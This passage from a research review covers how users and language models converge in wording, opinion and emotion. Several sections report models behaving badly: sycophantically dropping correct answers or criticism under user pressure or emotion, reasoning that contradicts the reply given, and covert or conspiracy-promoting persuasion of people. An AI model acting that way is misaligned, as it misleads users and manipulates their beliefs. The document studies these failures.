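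However, a general decline in "I" can't explain the growing gap, because it would bring users closer to GPT-4o's style in every conversation, including the ones used for comparison. Something must have differed from one conversation to the next. Conversations may settle into genres, such as role-play, where both sides often say "I" and "you", or translation, where neither does. The gap grew only in the 626 conversations that the researchers' keywords couldn't assign to a topic, which included role-play, translation and casual chat. It didn't grow in the 465 conversations about coding.

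The trend also shrinks by half and loses statistical significance when the first of the ten user turns is left out, though this leaves less data. Only 50.2% of individual conversations moved toward the model.

Blevins ran 32 tests for a trend, covering users and models, two kinds of word, and eight languages. Ten showed a significant change, some upward and some downward. Users and models matched each other's function words more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese. In English, neither side's function-word score changed.

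The two studies' results for users can be partly reconciled. Users could respond to the model to the same degree at every turn and still grow more similar to it over the conversation. Blevins's score also averages nine categories of function word, which could hide a change in pronouns. The model's large initial effect is harder to reconcile. If GPT-4o's pattern held for the older models, ChatGPT's score should have dropped after its first reply, but in English it stayed level. The difference between users and models is therefore well supported, but the evidence that users slowly move toward the model comes from one study of one model. In that study's smaller sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, the users' trend was about the same size but not significant.

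### How people write to a chatbot

Users also begin with a different style when they write to a model. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customer-service messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary, but they were no more informative, clear or emotional.

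The messages come from the stage when customers explain what they want, before either side has had much to adapt to. Zhang and Yu suggest that people see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to interpret nuance. Their data come from company logs rather than an experiment, so the two groups of customers may also have had different problems. Still, researchers who compare conversations with chatbots to conversations between people need to check how each one began, or they could mistake this initial difference for divergence.

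Experiments suggest that the task and the user's beliefs both affect how users word their messages. In *Human Alignment*, players of a cooperative word game tried to agree on a shared word with either a language model or a person. They used more self-referential language with the model, and how they aligned also depended on what they believed their partner was. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), students describing pictures wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other students.

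### Why a model copies its context

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one. The model learned to calculate these probabilities in pretraining, from text in which words tend to recur. A writer who has called something a "cab" will probably call it a "cab" again, so a model predicts better if it makes "cab" more likely after the word first appears.

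*Do language models accommodate their users?* suggests the same explanation for style. Much of the training text consists of complete documents by a single author, so the best prediction is usually more of the same style. In a chat, the text the model continues includes the user's messages, so it carries over some of their style.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a circuit inside language models that does some of this copying. It uses attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation for the current one. Suppose the user has written "confirmation number" and the model has just produced "your confirmation". One head has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "number" is marked as having followed "confirmation". A second head, called an induction head, uses these records to find what followed "confirmation" earlier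 in the text, and makes that token, "number", more likely to come next.

The circuit works the same way whether the user or the model wrote the earlier phrase. It explains how a model completes a phrase, but not why the model started with "confirmation" instead of "reference", or why its rate of prepositions would move toward the user's. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match similar text as well as identical text, which might account for some of this. Blevins and the other researchers who measured wording did not look inside the models, so the connection to convergence with users is an inference.

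A system's training can also outweigh the context. *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems* (Shi, Sen and Lipani, 2023) tested four older booking systems. When a user asked for a "confirmation number", a person replying in the same dialogue repeated the term, but all four systems replied with a "reference number", because that phrase was more common in their training data or was built into their templates.

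Post-training could strengthen copying if the people who rate replies like to hear their own words back, or weaken it by giving the model its own firm style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* compared eight Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each of the sixteen versions took over one speaker's part from the sixth turn of existing dialogues, which came from DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews and averaged between 9 and 18 turns. The other speaker's lines stayed as written, so they did not respond to what the model said.

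Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models usually matched the preceding line more closely than a random line would have. In 79% of the combinations of model and collection, the model also repeated a larger share of the other speaker's words than the person it replaced. The instruction-tuned models generally matched the other speaker less than the pretrained ones did. The main exception was names, which the instruction-tuned models repeated more often than people did.

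Some of the pretrained models' matching was probably accidental. The largest pretrained Llama rarely used quantifiers such as "some", whatever the other speaker had just said. Only 27% of the preceding lines contained a quantifier, so the model often matched the other speaker just by not using one.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed grammar in the DailyDialog part of the same data. A program broke each line into grammatical rules, such as a verb phrase made up of a verb and a noun phrase, and Eberstadt counted how many rules from the preceding line reappeared in the reply. Instruction-tuned models repeated more of them than either the pretrained models or the people they replaced.

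However, their replies also shared more rules with unrelated lines, because they contained more kinds of rule. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of rules, instruction tuning lowered the odds of repeating a given rule by about 40%. Post-training seems to have made the replies more grammatically varied but less influenced by the other speaker's grammar.

This is another reason to be careful with the WildChat scores. ChatGPT is post-trained and writes long replies, so its replies could have a lot in common with a user's message without being especially responsive to it. The models in these tests were also limited to 40 tokens per reply, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary chats.

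### Two models in conversation

Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had GPT-4o talk to itself. They used system prompts to give 17 copies different styles and had every pair discuss what makes a day good. This produced 124 usable conversations, about as long as the telephone calls in Switchboard.

The researchers took the grammatical rules that one speaker used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. For comparison, they checked the first half of an unrelated conversation. The odds of finding a rule were about 22% higher in the real partner's half (a coefficient of 0.198). The same test on 650 calls between people gave about 26% (0.228), so by this measure GPT-4o adapted to its partner's grammar nearly as much as people do.

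*Who Accommodates Whom?* also used Switchboard and found that callers' grammar and function words were less alike from one turn to the next than those of strangers. Both results can be true, because someone answering a question has little reason to repeat its grammar but may use the same structure several minutes later. How much a model resembles people therefore depends partly on how far apart the compared turns are.

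Kandra and colleagues also ran 506 conversations between the same two copies and compared their grammar every 200 words. Their grammar grew steadily more alike, fastest at the start. But both copies were GPT-4o, so they would also have grown alike if each had drifted from its assigned style back toward the default. The first test controls for this by comparing partners with speakers from other conversations, but this one does not.

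### Is it entrainment?

Language models show entrainment if the term just means reusing a partner's words for the same thing, but psychologists often mean more than that. Brennan and Clark argue that a shared name rests on an agreement with a particular partner, and Giles argues that people converge partly to win approval. Nobody has shown that a language model's convergence depends on such an agreement or on a desire for approval.

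Kandra and colleagues avoid the words "alignment" and "priming" and call what they observed "adaptation". They argue that a model keeps no explicit record of how its partner talks and makes no conscious decision to coordinate. They see a resemblance to priming, because earlier text makes certain later choices more likely. But they note that psychologists usually treat priming as short-lived, while a model can draw on the exact wording of the whole conversation. That difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Dell and Ferreira review evidence that structural priming in people can last.

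Jones and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing for an agreement. They had 109 students play 50 rounds of a game with one partner, either another student or GPT-5, without telling them which. The partners took turns describing ten abstract figures made of geometric shapes, and each figure came up five times. Pairs of students cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 and ended up choosing the right figure 93% of the time. Two copies of GPT-5 playing together reached 99%, but they were still writing 56 words per description.

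Mixed pairs did much worse. By the last ten rounds, they were writing about 30 words and choosing the right figure only about 70% of the time. People tended to use analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied more on the shapes and often didn't adopt the names that students proposed. Repeating "file" in an answer about files is easier, so a high noun score in ordinary chats doesn't show that a model will settle on a name with its user.

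A pact also depends on the partner's acceptance, so a speaker should be more likely to keep a description that worked. Students did this, and so did GPT-5 when paired with another copy of itself. When GPT-5 described figures to a student, earlier success had no clear effect on its descriptions. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. It then reused successful descriptions more, and the mixed pairs' messages became as short as those between students. But the mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often than pairs of students did, and reused fewer words from one description to the next.

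GPT-5's reuse of a name can therefore depend on whether the name worked, at least under some instructions, but this doesn't show that the model has an agreement with a particular person. Researchers could test for one by repeating Brennan and Clark's change of partners. They would leave the earlier conversation in the context, tell the model that somebody new has taken over, and see whether it keeps using the old names. Until then, "entrainment" is a reasonable name for the behaviour if it is used without implying a cause.

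### Limiting mimicry

Developers have a reason to encourage matching, since people who match each other's style tend to get on better. But a chatbot that matches the style of every message will change its style whenever the user does. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) compares several rules for limiting these changes. Brandt replayed users' messages from ten-minute chats between 162 online participants and a companion chatbot called Kagami, and calculated how the chatbot's style would have changed under each rule.

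A program described the style of each message with eight numbers, including informality, sentiment, sentence length and the share of function words, scaled so that zero was the chatbot's usual style. Synchrony is a reply's similarity to the user's latest message, and stability is its similarity to the chatbot's previous reply. Brandt measured both with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers but ignores their magnitude, and runs from −1 to 1.

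The most successful rule in this test combined smoothing with a cap. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. Measure the user's current style, *u*, and take the chatbot's previous style, *b*.
2. Blend the two to get a target: (1 − α) × *b* + α × *u*. With α at 0.5, the target is halfway between them.
3. Find the step from *b* to the target.
4. If the step is longer than 0.25, shorten it to 0.25 without changing its direction.
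5. Turn the resulting style into instructions, such as to adopt a casual tone, and add them to the system prompt.

Suppose only informality changes. The chatbot is at 0, and the user jumps to 2 and stays there. With no limit, the chatbot jumps to 2 as well. Smoothing alone takes it to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. With the cap added, it moves to 0.25, then 0.5, then 0.75, and needs six turns to reach 1.5. Smoothing makes no difference during those six turns, because half the remaining distance is never less than the cap. This explains why Brandt got nearly identical results from the cap with and without smoothing on three public dialogue collections.

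When the chatbot copied the user without a limit, synchrony was 1.000 and stability was 0.542. The combined rule raised stability by 62%, to 0.878, and lowered synchrony by 17%, to 0.829. With this rule, the chatbot switched between formal, neutral and informal language in 9% of turns, down from 25%.

The loss of synchrony looks small partly because of how Brandt measured it. In the example, the chatbot's first step covers only an eighth of the distance to the user, but it goes in exactly the user's direction, so the cosine similarity is already 1. A user might still find the chatbot far more formal than they are.

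The calculation also assumed that the chatbot would write in exactly the style requested. When Brandt had GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 write the replies for 25 of the chats, the rule raised stability by 0.131 and 0.163 respectively, and lowered synchrony by 0.083 for both. The drop in synchrony varied more between the public collections, where the calculated synchrony was 0.903 for conversations about emotional situations and 0.550 for small talk between people with assigned personas.

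The combined rule limits how fast the chatbot's style can change but not how far, so a chatbot that is stable in this sense can still lose its original character. If a user stays informal for long enough, the chatbot will eventually become just as informal. Another version of the rule also limits how far the chatbot can move from its usual style. Brandt tested all of these rules on messages that users had already written, so the results don't show whether people would have adapted to a steadier chatbot or liked it better.

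## Opinions: who persuades whom

Experiments that measure stance find that both users and models can change their opinions during a conversation. Studies of wording can't show this, because a model can borrow a user's words and still disagree with the user. Models often abandon a position within ten exchanges if the other party keeps arguing, although in most of these experiments the other party is also a model. People move by about 14 points on a 100-point scale after a short conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, but hardly at all when a chatbot inserts arguments during everyday use. Few experiments measure opinion change on both sides of the same conversation.

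### What arguing and reading do to a model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model a question, had it carry out one of four tasks, and then asked the question again with the task still in its context. In the debate task, two models took sides and tried to convince each other over ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading task, they put up to 80,000 words of political writing into the model's context. In the research task, the model searched the web for such writing and wrote a report.

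For debate and persuasion, the researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, choosing requests that one model would help with and another would refuse. For reading and research, they used 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. They also gave each model practical tasks in which its choice of tool or action implied a position, since its actions might not match its stated views. For example, a model might argue for veganism but still book a steakhouse.

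Each cell below lists the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
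| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, but the two changed their actions about equally often. Geng and colleagues say Claude shifted less under persuasion partly because it often refused the safety requests. Its refusals tended to convince the other model that the requests were harmful.

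Some answers would probably have changed without any task, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Such random changes must be rare in GPT-5's stated political positions, since only 1.7% changed after research. Actions may be less stable, as Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 23.6% of its actions after research but only 9.5% of its stated positions. Random variation may therefore explain much of the change in actions.

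Geng and colleagues also followed GPT-5 and Claude through two to ten rounds of persuasion. The models' stated positions changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation continued. Someone who only asked a model for its opinion would miss the later changes in its actions.

The models' answers shifted toward the politics of the texts they read. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models' first answers leaned progressive and had further to move. To find which passages were responsible, the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but this made no consistent difference. On the small set of questions tested this way, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences hidden. The models seem to have picked up the general outlook of the texts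 as well as their arguments on each question.

In debate and persuasion, the partner was always another model, which can produce a fluent new argument every round. Most users don't argue like that, so the figures are probably too high for ordinary chats. They are a better guide to systems in which models work with each other, and to what a determined user could achieve by pasting in arguments written by a model.

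### Good and bad reasons to change an answer

One possible cause of these changes is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier judgement. But a model should change its answer when it is given a good argument. The model may also be role-playing. Geng and colleagues told their debaters to take sides, and a model could treat the final question as part of the debate.

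*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats the difference between sycophancy and reasonable updating as one of degree. A user's belief is often some evidence of the truth, but a sycophantic model moves toward that belief further than the evidence justifies. A pharmacist who tells a model that it has the wrong dose gives it a reason to reconsider, but repeating the claim four more times adds little to that reason.

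*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns this into two conditions. The first is that pressure alone should leave the model's answers unchanged:

P(answer | pressure, context, question) = P(answer | context, question)

The second condition is that the probabilities should change when the evidence in the context changes. A model that ignored that evidence would meet the first condition but not the second. The second condition is weak as written, because a change in the wrong direction also satisfies it.

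*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a practical test, which the researchers ran on four small open models. After the model answers a question, the simulated user does one of three things:

- suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure
- supplies a reference note containing real evidence
- states the same evidence as a personal opinion, beginning "I think"

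The researchers count how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. They also compare the note with the opinion to see whether the model responds to the evidence or to who provides it.

*BASIL* (2025) compares models' estimates with those derived from probability theory, and finds that sycophancy sometimes brings a model closer to the right estimate. Checking whether the final answer is correct therefore isn't enough to detect sycophancy. Suppose the evidence should raise a model's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%, but the model goes only to 65%. If the user then says they believe the claim and the model moves to 78%, its estimate has improved because of sycophancy rather than the evidence.

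To test the effect of role-taking, researchers could copy a finished debate into a new context and present it as a transcript of two other speakers. The model would see the same arguments but have no side to defend and no partner to agree with. If its answer changed as often as before, the arguments would be enough to explain the change. Researchers could also tell a model to take a side and then ask for its own view before anyone has argued with it. Any change would then have to come from the role.

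### When the user is upset

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges people more gently when it is talking to them. The researchers gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions, then sent the same post as a message from the user. When addressing the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical verdicts, the lowest rate of the seven, and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%, the highest. Llama became more critical in 4.0% of the cases where it could have, and Claude never did.

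Part of this difference may simply come from the prompts. The first asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model might have left out its verdict because it wasn't explicitly asked for one.

That problem doesn't affect the study's main result, which concerns the user's emotions. Here Li and colleagues compared replies to the same message with and without a line in the system prompt about how the user had been feeling. The line made the models drop their criticism more often, on average by 12.9 percentage points if it said the user was lonely, 10.3 if distressed and 7.8 if joyful. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude changed little when the system prompt mentioned the emotion, but significantly more when the user had mentioned it in an earlier message.

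The researchers also used about 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models rarely went from disagreeing to agreeing, but a user's negative emotions often led them to stop taking a position. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of going from disagreement to no stance rose by 63 percentage points, although it had initially disagreed with only about 40 posts. All of these results come from single replies, with at most one exchange beforehand, so they don't show whether the effect grows as a user keeps talking about how they feel.

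A model can be kind without being sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants to call the delay deliberate. The model should keep its view that nothing proves intent if the team lead only says "I need you to take my side", but change it if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate. In either case, it can acknowledge that the situation is frustrating.

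Pulipaka and colleagues score a model's judgement and its sympathy separately, whereas some earlier tests counted every changed answer as sycophancy or marked models down for sympathy. Each conversation has five messages from a simulated user and five replies. Under pressure from this user, the eight models tested tended either to give way or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that had made another model fail, so the failure rates don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

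### Twenty-five rounds of disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran much longer conversations with four commercial models from 2026. The simulated user held a false belief and had instructions never to concede. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and maintained this for several exchanges, but gave in at the twelfth.

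Each conversation began with one of 200 prompts, half of them questions that assumed something untrue and half requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. It ended after 25 turn pairs, or earlier if the model asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. Partial concessions didn't count. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

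The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had given in by the 5th, 10th and 25th exchange.

| Model | False claims: 5th / 10th / 25th | Stereotypes: 5th / 10th / 25th |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 / 93 / 97 | 41 / 54 / 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 / 76 / 92 | 30 / 46 / 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 / 62 / 74 | 9 / 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 / 45 / 65 | 0 / 10 / 20 |

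The false-claim figures include between two and eight conversations per model in which the model never gave the correct answer. All the percentages are cumulative, so they could only rise. The conversations in which a model was still holding out are a better test of whether continued pressure makes it more likely to give in. After five exchanges, Claude was still holding out on 58 false claims, and it gave in on 20 of them (34%) in the next five. After 20 exchanges it was holding out on 28, and it gave in on two of those in the last five. The longer conversations revealed failures that a five-exchange test would miss, but Claude became less likely to give in as they went on. The remaining claims were probably the ones it could rebut most easily.

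Reasonable updating can't explain much of this. The simulated user wrote one sentence at a time and picked from 24 tactics, 23 of which were fallacies. Some of the models also produce readable reasoning before they reply, and in 50–89% of the cases Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals worked best, and the model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used one.

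Tang and colleagues found that models gave in far more often to a simulated user who adapted to each reply than to a prewritten script, so the rates depend heavily on the user. They could be much lower with real users, few of whom would cross-examine a chatbot for 25 exchanges without quitting or changing the subject.

### How far a model can move its user

In most of the experiments on users, the model is the persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The conversations had a median of six turn pairs and took about 14 minutes. Relative to a non-political chat, talking with a model moved people 13.9 points toward the model's side. Randomly chosen members of the public moved people 4.7 points toward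 their side, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3.

The debaters had researched the topics for about eight hours. A group of them then practised against the model and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations, which brought them to 9.7 points. The model lost its advantage over them only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its replies had averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54, and the limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

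Across the groups, people changed their opinions more when their partner made more claims, and the total number of claims predicted the size of the change better than the number of accurate claims did. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found that the truth had no consistent advantage in persuasion. Models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, though instructing them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting one.

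Models also change what people do. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour too. But in people, as in Geng's models, a change in stated opinion doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two effects can be uncorrelated.

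Opinions move during the conversation as well as between the two surveys. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tracked the positions that 403 people expressed in each message. Their positions moved steadily toward the model's side, but more slowly on political topics than on others. Some of this shift could be politeness, as it was for many of Asch's students, but the participants' survey answers moved in the same direction.

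People seem to be persuaded less when they argue back more. In Tomaino's (2026) experiments, reported in *From People to Prompts*, every participant talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their opinions more. Many people think of an AI's position as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Before a three-round conversation about an economic misconception, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. These participants pushed back more, and the model's effect on them was 28% smaller.

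### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments agreed to sit through an argument, which chatbot users rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was doing so. Over eight weeks, this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

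The effect is more likely to be small because the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The secrecy itself is unlikely to be the cause. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, so a covert argument should, if anything, work better than an open one.

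Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports one such experiment, found that models are more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Both results can hold, since a model may be very persuasive in a conversation that few people would choose to have. The eight-week result covers only one policy, and a chatbot might have more influence on subjects its users raise every day, such as their health or relationships.

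A writing assistant makes suggestions about whatever the user is writing. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar effects on other issues, and most of their participants didn't notice the bias. These results resemble those of Higgins and Rholes, who found that students came to remember a man the way they had described him. Writing a view down may help change the writer's mind, even when a machine supplies some of the words.

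### Comparing the two directions

GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers, and people moved by 13.9 points. The first figure is the share of answers that changed and the second is the average size of the shift, so they don't show that models are four times as easy to persuade. Suppose a model rates its agreement with ten claims at 45 out of 100, and an argument raises every rating to 55. All ten answers flip from disagreement to agreement, though the average shift is only 10 points. If the ten ratings instead fall from 95 to 55, the average shift is 40 points, but no answer flips.

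Geng and colleagues measured both how often answers flipped and how far ratings moved, and the two measures rank the persuasion techniques differently. Facts flipped 72.7% of GPT-5's answers and moved its ratings by 29.4 points, while appeals to values flipped only 60.8% but moved the ratings by 35.6 points. The two measures also give different impressions in the experiments on people. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of those who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to a model, which sounds much larger than a shift of 13.9 points.

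The 21 points in the eight-week study are a third kind of figure, the change in the share of people who support a policy, relative to a comparison group. For example, if 30% of people switch to supporting the policy and 9% switch away, the share rises by 21 points, even though 39% changed their answer.

Debate moved the four models by 13 to 29 points on the 0–100 scale, much closer to the figure for people. The comparison is still rough because the questions were different and only the figure for people subtracts the change in a control group. The figure for models counts any movement away from the side the model started on, even if an extreme first answer would have been milder on a second try without the debate.

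A fairer comparison would measure both parties in the same conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 616 people in the UK. Most talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far, while a control group recorded their own views instead. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism has gone too far, to maintain that it has not gone far enough, or to take no particular position, without telling it to persuade anyone.

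Participants gave their own opinion on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Compared with the control group, they moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model maintained that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it maintained the opposite. When the model had no assigned position, they still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough", which suggests GPT-4o leans that way by default.

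GPT-4o also argued less well for the "too far" position. It engaged with the reasons of 91.7% of the users who already agreed with that position, but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. With the others, it tended to hedge or change the subject. This may reflect the model's leanings, or that side may have fewer widely accepted arguments.

Frantzi and colleagues called a conversation sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's view or softened its disagreement until it posed no real challenge. By this standard, 98% of conversations were sycophantic when the model had no assigned position, and about 87% were when it had one. Sycophancy made users feel that the model agreed with them, but it had no detectable link to changes in their opinions. But this test was weak because so few conversations were free of sycophancy. The data are consistent with an effect of nearly half a point in either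 direction, which is larger than the shift produced by the model with no assigned position.

Users' messages varied more in meaning than the model's did, but this doesn't show whose opinions moved more. Similarity in meaning is a poor measure of agreement, since "feminism has gone too far" and "feminism hasn't gone far enough" are opposing views on the same topic. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4o for its own opinion before and after the conversations.

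In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang and colleagues measured how both sides' stances changed when 266 people discussed controversial topics with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stance moved considerably further, towards theirs. Personalising the chatbot made both sides shift more. If each keeps adopting the other's views, they may reinforce a false belief, as in the delusional spirals that some users have experienced.

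The two studies agree more than they seem to. In the voice study, the model with no assigned position also changed people's opinions only slightly, by the equivalent of about 4 points out of 100. When it was instructed to hold a position it already leaned toward, it moved them by nearly 10. So in an ordinary chat, the model probably changes its position more than the user does, but an instruction to hold its position can be enough to make it the persuader.

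## Emotional tone: who follows whom

Language models respond to the emotion in a user's messages, though more often with sympathy than with the same emotion. Most of the evidence that they match a user's emotion is correlational. There is causal evidence that models influence users' emotions, from a randomised trial in which people felt slightly better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one. But a month of warm conversations made no detectable difference to their wellbeing.

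### Companion chatbots on Reddit

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for friendship, romance and role-play. Users had posted screenshots of the conversations on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The median screenshot showed five turns, counting both sides.

A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 on 28 labels, and the researchers used eight of them. They estimated how much the chatbot's score for an emotion rose with the user's score in the previous turn. All eight slopes were positive, in descending order: joy (0.333), love (0.308), optimism (0.191), sadness (0.166), disgust (0.118), anger (0.113), fear (0.089) and surprise (0.068). The paper's text gives the range as 0.089 to 0.333, which leaves out surprise. With a slope of 0.113, a rise of 0.5 in the user's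 anger score goes with a rise of about 0.06 in the chatbot's.

Chu and colleagues also looked at spikes, meaning the first user turn in a conversation that scored above 0.5 for an emotion. For all eight emotions, the chatbot's score after a spike was higher than its own average for that emotion. They describe this as amplifying the user's emotion, but the test doesn't show that the reply was more emotional than the message, and the low slopes suggest it usually wasn't. The scores also reflect how confident the classifier is that an emotion is present, rather than how strong it is.

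As with wording, some of the similarity probably comes from a shared topic, such as a ghost story in which both characters sound frightened. The researchers found that the emotions of real partners followed more similar paths than those of randomly paired ones, but the random partners came from different conversations, and therefore often from different stories. In another test, they compared the average similarity between the two sides' scores (0.46) with zero. Since none of the scores can be negative, unrelated messages would usually have an average similarity above zero too.

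Users also chose what to post. In one screenshot, a user swears at a chatbot, which screams in rage and asks what the problem is. An exchange like that is more interesting to share than one in which the chatbot politely changes the subject, so the collection probably overstates how often chatbots match their users. The user usually spiked first in seven of the eight emotions, which suggests that users set the tone. But a five-turn screenshot may leave out the start of the conversation.

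### Three ways to answer an angry user

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord has kept my whole deposit and won't answer my calls. I'm furious." A model can match the anger by expressing it just as strongly, acknowledge it without expressing it, or amplify it by sounding angrier than the user. The table gives an invented reply of each kind, with invented scores. The user's message scores 0.80 for anger, and the user and the model both score 0.05 when the user is calm. The slope is the rise in the model's score from this calm level divided by the rise in the user's.

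| Manner | Reply | Anger score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | "That's outrageous. I'm furious too." | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Acknowledging | "No wonder you're angry. Let's check what your contract says about the deposit." | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Amplifying | "He's a thief and he's laughing at you. Make him pay for this!" | 0.95 | 1.2 |

All three replies score above the model's calm level, so all three would count as a rise after a spike. The acknowledging reply scores above that level only because it mentions anger. Its slope is still higher than the 0.113 that Chu and colleagues found, so ordinary sympathy could explain their result for anger. The result could also occur if chatbots fully matched the user's anger about one time in nine and otherwise ignored it.

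Sadness is harder to interpret, because people often show sympathy by sounding sad. A classifier may well score "I'm so sorry about your dog" as sad, though it is a kind reply to a grieving user. Overall, the companion chatbots expressed more sadness, joy and optimism than their users and less anger and disgust, which looks more like comforting users than copying them.

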